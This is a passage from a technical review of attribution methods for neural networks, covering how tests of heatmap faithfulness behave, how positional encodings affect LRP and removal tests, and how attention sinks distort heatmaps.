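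Even with perfect labels, grammar determines which verb is correct but not how the model chooses it. In "These keys to the cabinet are", "These" also shows that the subject is plural, and a model may well use it. No method put more than 41% of its positive relevance on the subject. The rest may be partly error and partly relevance on words the model really used.

### Boxes and outlines drawn by people

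For ordinary photos, the usual reference is a box around the object or a mask that traces its outline. The Pointing Game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside that region, is often easy to pass. In the photos that Nishankar and colleagues used, the box covered 59% of the image on average, and a random pixel fell inside it 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92.

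They also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, where a uniform heatmap would score 18%. Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game score on three transformers, but only 51%, 60% and 55% of its attribution fell inside the outline. No method exceeded 60% on any model. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

The main problem is that the model may not use the object, and a more exact outline doesn't fix that. Suppose a ship fills 20% of a photo, and the model relies on the water, as in the earlier example. A faithful heatmap might put 90% of its attribution on the water and 10% on the ship. It would score 0.10, half the score of a uniform heatmap. An edge detector that traced the hull without using the model might score 0.80. The test gives higher scores to heatmaps that look the way a person would expect, so it measures plausibility.

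Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. If every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, a model will learn to rely on the cross, and a user would probably reject a heatmap that correctly highlights it. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) likewise notes that high scores on irrelevant regions may come from a poor attribution method or a flawed model, and that it is hard to tell which.

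Wróbel and colleagues measured the share of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box for DAVE and six other methods. On ViT-B, LeGrad, which adds up gradients with respect to the attention weights, scored higher than AttnLRP on this measure (0.80 to 0.61) but lower in the grid pointing game (0.48 to 0.58). Gradient × input had a box score of 0.55, but a uniform heatmap would have scored slightly higher if the boxes were about as large as in Nishankar and colleagues' photos.

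Wróbel and colleagues also tested DAVE on B-cos transformers, which have a built-in explanation because the network computes its output by multiplying the input by weights that depend on that input. On one of these models, DAVE's box score was 0.79 and the built-in explanation's was 0.69. They count this as an improvement. However, the built-in explanation describes the model's actual computation, so a higher score may only mean that averaging over altered copies moves attribution towards the object. The same doubt applies to segmentation scores for LRP with positional encodings.

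An outline is a much better reference if the background can't help the model identify the class. Domeniconi and colleagues placed small circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from *Where's Waldo?*. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new. The models still reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes. But the outline doesn't show which part of a shape they used. A model might recognise a triangle by a single corner, and a heatmap of that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

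### Checking the removal tests

Domeniconi and colleagues also used their shapes to check the metrics. They applied ten attribution methods to four networks, one of them a transformer, and measured how similar each heatmap was to the true outline. They then calculated how strongly these similarities correlated with scores from metrics that don't use the outline.

Average Drop had the lowest correlation. This metric multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the model's confidence falls, so a heatmap of all 1s gets a perfect score. On ImageNet photos, a heatmap that was 0.5 at almost every pixel scored about as well as real attribution methods. ROAD, the removal test with noisy filling, gave such trivial heatmaps low scores.

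The study's own metric, ARCC, had the highest correlation. It combines ROAD with two other measures. One gives higher scores to heatmaps that highlight little of the image, and the other to heatmaps that stay the same when the method is applied again to the highlighted parts. Many of the shapes were deliberately small, which gave ARCC an advantage because it favors small highlighted areas. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with known parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

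### Do the results carry over to ordinary inputs?

| Design | Basis for the answer | What a low score shows | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFull | Missing connections | The method marks inputs that can't matter | Whether it ranks the other inputs correctly |
| Planted shortcut | Training data and accuracy checks | The method misses a cue the model needs | Whether it finds weaker, natural cues |
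| Subject–verb agreement | Grammar | The method is wrong or the model uses other words | Whether it finds every word the model used |
| Box or outline | Human judgement | The heatmap differs from what people expect | Whether the model used the object |

Even a clear failure on DiFull may not occur in other models. Grad-CAM fails DiFull because it averages gradients over all locations. But an ordinary ResNet averages its last feature maps over all locations before it computes the logit, so the gradient with respect to those maps is the same everywhere and Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. In a vision transformer that computes its logit from the classification token, the gradient can differ between locations, so averaging could lose information there.

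An attribution method that works well on one model may not work well on another. The gradient norm found planted shortcuts in BERT with a precision of at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and rule. It also did well on BERT in the grammar benchmark, which uses real sentences with no planted tokens. These results support Bastings and colleagues' advice to use it when looking for simple token shortcuts in BERT. On Llama, however, it was barely better than a random ranking.

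Planted tokens are also unusually easy to find because they don't occur in normal text and they determine the label completely. A real review may contain a dozen weak, overlapping cues. Missing a planted token is a good reason not to rely on a method to find similar shortcuts in that model, but a method that finds the token may still miss subtler cues. Like tests with planted tokens, tests with distractor passages assume that the researcher knows where the evidence is.

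Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a specific shortcut that the model is suspected of using. A developer who thinks a model relies on ratings could plant a similar multi-token shortcut in a copy of the training data, train the same type of model on that copy, and use whichever attribution method finds the shortcut most reliably.

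## How do positional encodings change attributions and their test scores?

In the ordered-pair shortcut described earlier, every example contains both #0 and #1, and only their order determines the label, so the model has to use its positional encoding. Yet a heatmap gives each token one score, with no separate score for position. LRP methods for transformers have usually left positional encodings out of the calculation.

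Positions also cause problems outside LRP. Some attribution methods tend to give higher scores to tokens at the start or end of a text, whatever those tokens are. When a removal test deletes a token, every later token shifts one position earlier, which can change the output even if the deleted token carried no evidence.

### Four kinds of positional encoding

The attention formula doesn't account for word order, so without a positional encoding, BERT would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same output. Text generators still get some information about order without one, because each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

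A learned encoding is a table with one trained vector for each position. The model adds the vector for position i to the embedding of whichever token stands there:

xᵢ = E(wᵢ) + P(i)

BERT, GPT-2 and the vision transformer DeiT work this way. The original transformer used a sinusoidal encoding, which also adds a vector at the input but computes its entries from a fixed formula:

P(i, 2k) = sin(i / 10000^(2k/D))

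P(i, 2k + 1) = cos(i / 10000^(2k/D))

Here D is the number of entries in the vector. The first pair of entries repeats about every six positions, and the last pair only after tens of thousands.

In rotary positional encoding (RoPE), every attention layer splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by 10° per position, a query at position 7 turns by 70° and a key at position 4 by 40°. The rotations affect their dot product only through the difference, 30°, which is the same for positions 107 and 104. RoPE adds nothing to the embeddings and doesn't rotate the values. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma all use it.

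ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty from the raw attention score that grows with distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m differs between heads. With m = 0.5, the score of a token four places back drops by 2, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by e⁻², or about 0.14.

| Encoding | Where it enters | What it changes | If every token moves by the same amount |
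|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Once, at the input | Embeddings | The output can change |
| Sinusoidal | Once, at the input | Embeddings | The output can change |
| RoPE | Every attention layer | Queries and keys | The output stays the same |
| ALiBi | Every attention layer | Raw attention scores | The output stays the same |

### Giving relevance to positions

When LRP reaches the bottom of a model with learned encodings, it has a relevance for each entry of the sum z = E + P. Bakish and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, divide it with the ε-rule for addition:

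R(P) = P · R(z) / (E + P + ε)

If an entry of the embedding is 3, the matching entry of the positional encoding is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 8, a proportional split assigns 6 to the token and 2 to its position. A heatmap that shows only the 6 omits a quarter of the relevance. The positional share was 16.75% in DeiT-Tiny, 22.39% in DeiT-Small and 9.22% in DeiT-Base.

Their lemma that ignoring positions violates conservation applies only to encodings added at the input. Even for those encodings, how much relevance is lost depends on where the calculation stops. An implementation that stops at z and reports its relevance gives the token all 8 and loses nothing, but it can't show how much of the 8 came from the position.

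For RoPE, their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), treats the rotation as one factor in a product and the query or key as the other. It splits the relevance equally, as AttnLRP does for other products. In each layer, the position of token i receives

R(positionᵢ) = ½ R(rotated queryᵢ) + ½ R(rotated keyᵢ)

If the rotated query has a relevance of 4 and the rotated key 2, the position gets 3. A token's final score is the sum of the positive entries of its embedding's relevance and the positive entries of its positional relevance from every layer. Keeping the layers separate prevents a negative value in one layer from cancelling a positive value in another.

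Bakish and colleagues also prove that their rules for RoPE satisfy conservation. The proof assumes that the underlying LRP method conserves relevance, but AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't conserve it. The final step breaks conservation anyway, because it discards all negative values.

The argument that older rules are unfaithful for RoPE and ALiBi is based on a small example that leaves out the softmax. In the example, a model with ALiBi reads two tokens, its query and key weights are zero, and every token has the same constant value vector b. LRP gives both tokens a score of zero. Bakish and colleagues call this unfaithful because the output depends on position in their calculation. With a softmax, the attention weights sum to one, so the output is b regardless of position and zero is the right score for both tokens.

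Ordinary scores, which give positions no credit of their own, can also identify the right tokens when position matters. In the ordered-pair task, replacing either #0 or #1 breaks the rule, so both tokens should rank highly. In BERT, the gradient norm usually identified both.

The size of the positional share also depends on how the software computes attention. You et al. showed that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance, and the RoPE rule is built on them. Software can rotate the query and the key separately, or rotate only the key by the difference between their positions. Both give the same attention score. Suppose that score has a relevance of 8. With two rotations, the query and key sides get 4 each and give half of that to position, so position gets 4 in total. With one rotation, only the key side gives half to position, so position gets 2.

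The rule for ALiBi has a more serious problem, because its attributions depend on absolute positions while ALiBi uses only the distance between them. The rule gives part of the relevance to the distance i − j, then divides that part between the positions in proportion to i and −j. If the distance between positions 5 and 3 has a relevance of 2, the ε-rule gives them 5 and −3. For positions 105 and 103, it gives 105 and −103, although ALiBi treats the two pairs identically. The formula in the paper also omits the minus sign, so the shares no longer add up to 2. The experiments cover only RoPE and learned encodings, so they don't show how much this matters for ALiBi models.

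### Results on LLaMA and DeiT

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a variant that uses only positional relevance. They ran two removal tests on LLaMA models: "generation", which builds up the input, and "pruning", which cuts it down. The table shows the AU-MSE scores for generation; lower is better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
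| Quantised LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in every row. The gains in AUAC, the insertion score, were smaller, for example from 0.779 to 0.796 on LLaMA-2 7B and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-token prediction.

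The paper's largest improvement, 51% on Tiny-LLaMA, came from the position-only variant, which reduced the error from AttnLRP's 8.065 to 3.918. The full method, PA-LRP, reduced it to 4.915, a 39% improvement. In the pruning test, PA-LRP scored 4.082, slightly worse than AttnLRP's 4.030, although the paper states that PA-LRP did better on all metrics. AttnLRP's error was half as large in the pruning test, while the position-only variant's hardly changed, so these results are weak evidence for an improvement of either size.

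Keeping separate, positive-only sums for each layer also accounts for much of the improvement. Without them, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four scores for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Score | AttnLRP | PA-LRP without separate sums | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, AUAC (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.796 |
| Generation, AU-MSE (lower is better) | 7.629 | 7.124 | 6.521 |
| Pruning, AUAC (higher is better) | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
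| Pruning, AU-MSE (lower is better) | 6.548 | 7.158 | 6.325 |

So adding positional relevance alone isn't enough. Another useful comparison would be to apply the same positive-only sums to the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to queries and keys in each layer, without labeling any of it positional.

The position-only variant's scores were surprisingly close to AttnLRP's, which suggests that the relevance flowing through the attention weights is informative. It doesn't show that position alone identifies the important words, because in a RoPE model "positional" relevance is half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, which also depend on the words. A token whose key strongly matches a later query can get a high positional score because of its meaning.

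Bakish and colleagues tested DeiT by masking pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A higher score is better when they removed the least relevant pixels first, and a lower score is better when they removed the most relevant first. The last column shows how much the difference between the two scores (least relevant first minus most relevant first) changes from AttnLRP to PA-LRP.

| Model and explained class | Least relevant first, AttnLRP → PA-LRP | Most relevant first, AttnLRP → PA-LRP | Change in difference |
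|---|---|---|---|
| Base, predicted | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | +3.7 |
| Base, true | 47.5 → 50.2 | 8.0 → 9.2 | +1.5 |
| Small, predicted | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | +4.2 |
| Small, true | 45.1 → 47.9 | 9.8 → 8.5 | +4.1 |
| Tiny, predicted | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | +5.5 |
| Tiny, true | 37.5 → 42.6 | 2.5 → 3.2 | +4.4 |

PA-LRP did worse in three of the six comparisons when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but it did better in all six on the difference between removing the most relevant and the least relevant pixels first. These scores are better evidence than the pictures of whole snakes and sharks, but they would also fit a heatmap that covers more of the object. With such a heatmap, the background is removed first and the object stays intact for longer, but the heatmap doesn't necessarily identify the few patches that matter most.

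PA-LRP also did slightly better on plausibility, matching object outlines with a pixel accuracy 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher.

### Position bias in attribution methods

An attribution method can also give high scores to certain positions when the task doesn't make them important. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training models on random labels. The February 2026 version uses three artificial datasets, each with 8,000 training and 1,000 test examples of 20 tokens. One dataset mixes "table", "the" and full stops, another mixes full stops and commas, and the last puts a set of different punctuation marks in random order.

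Kamp and colleagues trained BERT, which has learned positional encodings, and ModernBERT, which has RoPE, on randomly labeled data with ten random seeds each. Because the labels were random, neither the tokens nor their positions could predict them on new examples, and the models performed at chance level. The researchers then applied six attribution methods: Partition SHAP, LIME, the gradient, integrated gradients, and the last two multiplied by the input. For each test example, they recorded only the highest-scoring token.

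If a method has no position bias, its top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed distribution P and the uniform distribution U:

JS(P, U) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ U log₂(U/M)], where M = ½(P + U)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, a method would score 0.27 if its top token fell in the first half of the text 80% of the time and its choices were spread evenly within each half. A method that always chose the first token would score 0.92. The same formula applied to token types instead of positions gives the lexical bias.

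These are the averages over the six methods:

| Dataset | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and method, but BERT had less lexical bias in 15. The trade-off between the two biases was clearest for the gradient. On ModernBERT, the gradient had a position bias of 0.66 and a lexical bias of only 0.01 for full stops and commas, and it strongly favoured the start of the text. With different punctuation marks, its position bias fell to 0.05 and its lexical bias rose to 0.56, so a researcher who checked only for position bias would have thought it almost unbiased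 on that dataset.

The results don't establish that RoPE reduces position bias, because ModernBERT also has more parameters than BERT (149 million versus 110 million), a different architecture and more varied training data. Isolating the effect of the encoding would require training models that differ only in their encoding.

It's also hard to separate the method's bias from the model's. A model trained on random labels still gives different outputs for different inputs, and those outputs may depend more on some positions than on others. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from the uniform distribution mixes both kinds of bias, so they also compared methods applied to the same model. The gradient differed most from the other methods in five of six cases, and for position, the method that differed most was always the furthest from uniform. This makes a fault in the gradient more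 likely but doesn't prove it, because the methods don't all measure the same thing.

### Why the usual faithfulness scores missed the bias

Kamp and colleagues expected a strongly biased method to look unfaithful in these experiments. But on the dataset with different punctuation marks, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method on both models. Sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. The gradient scored zero on both, like several less biased methods. (The paper's verbal definitions of the two metrics are swapped, but its formulas match the definitions used here.)

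They conclude that the metrics can't detect biased attributions if the model hasn't learned the task. This may be partly because the formulas use the probability of the correct label, which is random here. For example, removing the top token might always lower the predicted class's probability from 0.60 to 0.50. The prediction is correct half the time, so the correct label's probability falls by 0.10 in half the examples and rises by 0.10 in the other half. The average change is zero, although every removal had an effect. Measuring the predicted class's probability instead would avoid this cancellation.

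A second experiment used a task that the models could learn, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, and either all or none of them expressed a causal relation. Kamp and colleagues included all six orders of every set of three, so if one sentence supplied the strongest evidence, it appeared equally often at the start, middle and end. Both models had F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, above 0.98.

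The biases were smaller than on the random data, but some remained. On BERT, the top token was slightly more likely to be in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. On ModernBERT, the position bias for causal texts was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. Both methods explained the same predictions, so the choice of method alone can change how important a sentence's position seems.

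### Position bias in the model itself

If the model relies more on the start of a text, a faithful heatmap should show it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* how this reliance can arise in text generators independently of the training data.

Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer averages the three vectors again for the third token, but the first token now makes up half of the second vector and a third of the third. Its share of the third vector therefore rises to 61%, then to 79% after three layers. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added to an attention-only network without positional encodings.

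The theory omits residual connections and feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect is in a full language model. But it applies directly to attention rollout, which also multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. In a text generator, rollout will tend to favour early tokens even if no individual head is biased towards them. The fixed share that rollout gives the residual connection only makes this bias build up more slowly across layers.

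Relative encodings such as ALiBi and RoPE pull in the other direction, because they can reduce attention to distant tokens within each layer. For an ALiBi-style penalty with slope m, Wu and colleagues estimate that after t layers a token draws most on the token about

t / (eᵐ − 1)

places back. With m = 0.5, this is about 9 places after 6 layers and 18 after 12. A steeper slope favours nearby tokens, while more layers favour early ones. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect in their analysis, which considers only the pairs of entries that rotate slowly.

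Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small attention networks that had to find an item in a list and return its label. In training, the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. In testing, they put the same item at two positions, made only one of them correct, and then swapped which one was correct, so any difference in accuracy was due to position. Deeper networks were more biased towards the start of the list, whichever encoding they used. ALiBi-style penalties reduced this bias more than RoPE did.

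Training data can also create a position bias. When the correct item was always at the start or end during training, networks with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE did worst on items in the middle. Researchers have observed the same "lost in the middle" pattern in large language models.

A similar swap can help show whether a heatmap's bias comes from the model. The experimenter puts the same evidence at several positions, replaces it with neutral words each time, and compares the change in the output with the attribution the evidence received. If both are larger at the start, the model probably has the bias. If only the attribution is larger there, the bias more likely comes from the attribution method.

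### How deleting tokens moves the others

Removal tests can change positions by accident. If an experimenter deletes "film" from "the film was never dull", every later word moves one position earlier, so "was" moves from position 3 to position 2. With learned encodings, each of these words now has a different positional vector. With RoPE or ALiBi, distances between words on the same side of the gap stay the same, but "the" is now one place closer to every word after it.

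Research on making models faster shows how large this effect can be. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed image tokens from models that answer questions about pictures. In one experiment, they removed half of LLaVA's image tokens at regular intervals and asked the model to locate a described object. The remaining tokens stayed in order, but standard software renumbered their positions consecutively.

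| Image tokens | Accuracy in locating objects |
|---|---|
| All | 56.14% |
| Half, renumbered | 7.83% |
| Half, original positions | 47.08% |

Restoring the original position numbers recovered about four fifths of the loss. In a removal test, most of the drop would have come from the renumbering rather than the missing parts of the image. An attribution method could have earned a good deletion score by giving high ranks to tokens whose removal changed the positions of many others.

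The effect of changing position numbers depends heavily on the task. When Chien and colleagues kept the half of the tokens that received the most attention from the classification token, accuracy on GQA, a set of general questions about images, fell only from 61.93% to 60.43%. Keeping those tokens' original position numbers raised it to 61.44%. They also moved position numbers without removing any tokens. Accuracy in locating objects still fell, while GQA accuracy hardly changed. Anyone running a deletion test could use this control to separate the effect of changing positions from the effect of removing tokens.

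LLaVA's language model probably relies so much on these numbers because the image tokens contain little other information about location. A simple linear classifier could identify a token's original position from its vector with 98% accuracy after the first layer of the image encoder, but with only 3% accuracy near the end. A more complex classifier might have recovered more positions.

The results are consistent with LLaVA's language model using RoPE, which depends only on the distances between tokens. Deleting every other token halves those distances, whereas moving the whole sequence leaves them unchanged. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports the same contrast in Llama 3. For the sentence "The capital of France is", moving all positions by the same amount had no effect on the model's output, but stretching or compressing them visibly changed it.

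With learned encodings, even shifting the whole sequence can change a model's output. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) raised every token's position number without changing the words or the distances between them. GPT-2, OPT and BART became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while RoBERTa was largely unaffected. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when they started at the usual position. Its most likely next word is less sensitive, and stayed the same under moderate shifts in the 2025 study. A removal test that tracks probabilities may therefore detect an effect of renumbering that a test based on predicted labels misses.

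### Removing tokens without renumbering the rest

Replacing a word with a mask token keeps all the other words in place, but the mask itself can disturb the model. Vision transformers offer another option, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call dropping tokens. The order of the steps is important:

1. Split the image into patches and turn each patch into a vector.
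2. Add the positional encoding for each patch's place in the full image.
3. Remove the vectors of the unwanted patches.
4. Run the attention layers on the remaining vectors.

If the software removed patches before adding the positional encodings, every patch after a removed one would get the wrong position. In a 14 × 14 grid, removing the top-left patch would shift the other 195 back by one. The first patch of each lower row would move to the right end of the row above, so a shark's fin could appear on the opposite side of the picture.

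Jain and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 ImageNet photos. As they removed random patches, a ViT-S vision transformer usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, patches can only be blacked out, and its predictions often switched to classes such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the black squares. The architecture explains part of this difference, since ViT-S also did better than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out, though it did better still when they were dropped.

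The choice also affected a removal test of LIME explanations. On ResNet-50, removing the top-ranked patches changed predictions about as quickly as removing random ones. On ViT-S with dropped patches, removing the patches ranked highest by the model's own LIME explanations changed predictions clearly faster than using random rankings or explanations made for other models. Jain and colleagues also trained a version of ViT-S with half the patches missing, and its predictions changed at about the same rate as the original's, so ROAR-style retraining seems unnecessary for this model.

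The same approach works for text. With learned or sinusoidal encodings, the software adds the positional vectors before dropping any words. With RoPE, it rotates each remaining query and key according to its original position, as Chien and colleagues did. With ALiBi, it calculates the penalties from the original distances. Blocking all attention to a word has the same effect, as long as the software doesn't recalculate the positions from the attention mask.

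A language model has rarely seen a text jump from position 3 to position 8, so keeping the original positions isn't always more natural than renumbering. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test of an off-the-shelf model, attention masking produced far more out-of-distribution texts than deletion did. Gaps in the numbering may be one reason. It makes sense to run a deletion test both with and without renumbering. If the ranking of attribution methods changes, the test result depends on how the software handles positions.

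Masking a token also tests something different from dropping it, because a mask token replaces the word's embedding but leaves its position occupied. In the earlier example with an embedding of 3 and a positional encoding of 1, masking replaces the 3 and keeps the 1, while dropping the token removes both. The removal tests of PA-LRP used masking, so they never removed the positions to which the method assigns relevance. These tests can show that the method's combined scores rank tokens well, but not that it divides relevance correctly between a token and its position.

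## How do distracting tokens change attributions and their test scores?

A heatmap can highlight tokens that carry no evidence for the answer. Some are sink tokens, such as separators, full stops or the start token, which have little content but receive a large share of the model's attention. Others belong to distractor text, which means irrelevant words or sentences next to the real evidence. These highlights may be correct, because a token can change the output without being evidence for it. However, a viewer will probably take them for errors, and some tests count them as errors.

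### Where sinks appear

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In BERT, attention heads favour the classification token in early layers, the separator token in middle layers and punctuation in late layers. In text generators, the usual sinks are the first token, delimiters and words with little meaning. In vision transformers, they are patches of plain background.

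The survey gives a rule for detecting sinks. Token j is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average:

Σᵢ aᵢⱼ > τ · (average total per token)

Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average total a token receives is exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the input. With the survey's example threshold of τ = 1,000, the rule can't detect a sink in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so a short film review needs a much lower threshold.

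Su and colleagues add that a token is a sink only if it receives high attention and contributes little in comparison. Removing sinks from a heatmap is therefore awkward, because one first has to know how much each token contributed, which is what the heatmap was meant to show.

### Why sinks form

The softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, even if no token is relevant to what the head does. The head can still add almost nothing by putting its weight on a token with a very small value vector.

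*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) shows this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In the paper's example, the start token's value vector is the smallest and the apostrophe's is the largest, so the head changes the text's representation only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

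Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing information too much. Each attention layer averages vectors, and after many layers or over a long text the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Attention to the start token doesn't contribute to this mixing. When they changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if the start token was missing.

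If this explanation is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model had a strong sink at the first token, compared with 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on texts of only 128 tokens had almost no sinks. Attention-based heatmaps may therefore become less useful as models grow.

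### What a sink does to a heatmap

Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.80 and each of four words a weight of 0.05. The start token's value is 0 and the words' values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the head's output is 0.05 · 20 = 1. Removing the start token raises each word's weight to 0.25, and the output becomes 5.

A heatmap of attention weights would put 80% of its colour on the start token. CP-LRP would give that token a score of 0, and leave-one-out would give it −4.

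The effect of blocking attention follows a simple formula from Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*. If the blocked tokens had a total weight of a and contributed P to the head's output, and the other tokens contributed U, the output changes by

−P + [a / (1 − a)] · U

In the example, P is 0, U is 1 and a is 0.8, so the change is +4. The whole change comes from the words, whose contributions are now five times as large.

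Attention rollout already gives early tokens extra weight in text generators, and it makes sinks more prominent. If every other token puts 80% of its attention on the start token, 40% of the remaining weight moves to the start token in each layer and stays there. After 12 layers, all the other tokens together have about 0.2% of the total weight.

One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the size of the token's transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020. A sink with a tiny value vector then nearly disappears from the heatmap, along with any trace of its effect on the other tokens' weights.

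### A token without content can still matter

Barbero and colleagues trained small language models, with about 120 million parameters, in several ways, including one where the start token always came first and one where it had no fixed place. They then measured the loss on new texts with and without a start token.

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
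| Start token always first | With start token | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Start token always first | Without | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No fixed start token | With start token | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No fixed start token | Without | 65.15% | 2.70 |

An increase in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the correct next token became about 130 times less probable on average. The loss of the model trained without a fixed start token hardly changed, because that model uses whatever token comes first as its sink. Leave-one-out would therefore give the start token a very large score in one model and a score near zero in the other, although the two models predict text equally well.

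Some of the damage from removing the start token occurs because the first model never saw a text without it in training, so the input is out of distribution. But the start token clearly has a function in that model, so a definition of influence based on removal has to count the token as influential.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that the start token in a text generator can't receive information from any later token. Its vector is the same for a glowing review as for a hostile one, so it can't distinguish them and isn't evidence for a particular answer. However, the amount of attention other tokens give the start token can differ between reviews.

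Zhu and colleagues also changed this by letting the start token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, so that it carried a summary of the input. Later layers then attended less to the start token and more to the words and image patches. Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. Leaving the start token out of a heatmap of the altered model would discard information about the input, although the token itself is the same.

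### Should an evaluator score, exclude or hold sinks fixed?

In a removal test, it is safer to treat the start token like the chat template, keeping it in every test input and leaving it out of the ranking. Otherwise, if the model depends on the start token, the rest of the ranking would hardly affect the test score.

To compare a language model's answers with its written explanations, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) computes how much each depends on each prompt token, then correlates the two sets of scores. Tokens that only mark the structure of the prompt stay fixed while the attribution method perturbs the others, and the correlation excludes them. Otherwise, the answer and the explanation might look consistent merely because both depend on the template.

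Their paper is less clear about punctuation. The main text lists it among the excluded tokens, but an appendix note states that the main experiments kept it. Whether it was excluded could affect the results, because punctuation marks are common sinks.

Excluding punctuation is also riskier than excluding the start token. A full stop can receive information from the whole sentence before it, and BERT's separator from the entire input, so either may carry evidence from other words.

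After excluding tokens, software often rescales the remaining scores to sum to one, which hides how much it left out:

| | Start token | The | film | shines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Prediction 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Either, after exclusion and rescaling | – | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The two heatmaps become identical, although the words had 20% of the attribution in one and 80% in the other. The ranking of the words doesn't change, so a deletion curve over them stays the same, but metrics that use the sizes of the scores, such as MAS and the soft metrics, can change. An author should at least report the share of attribution they excluded.

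Rescaling is riskier with signed scores. Word scores of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.2 sum to only 0.1, so rescaling them to sum to 1 turns them into 6, −3 and −2.

For attention rollout, even the ranking can depend on when the software excludes the sink. Take a start token followed by words A and B, and leave out the residual connection for simplicity:

| Attention | To start token | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
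| Layer 1, from A | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Layer 1, from B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2, from B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the layers gives the start token 0.775, A 0.100 and B 0.125 for the output at B. Dropping the start token at the end and rescaling gives A 44% and B 56%. Dropping it and rescaling in each layer instead gives A 69% and B 31%. The results differ because A gives most of its attention to the start token in the first layer, and rescaling that layer reassigns all of that attention to A.

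### Sink patches and registers

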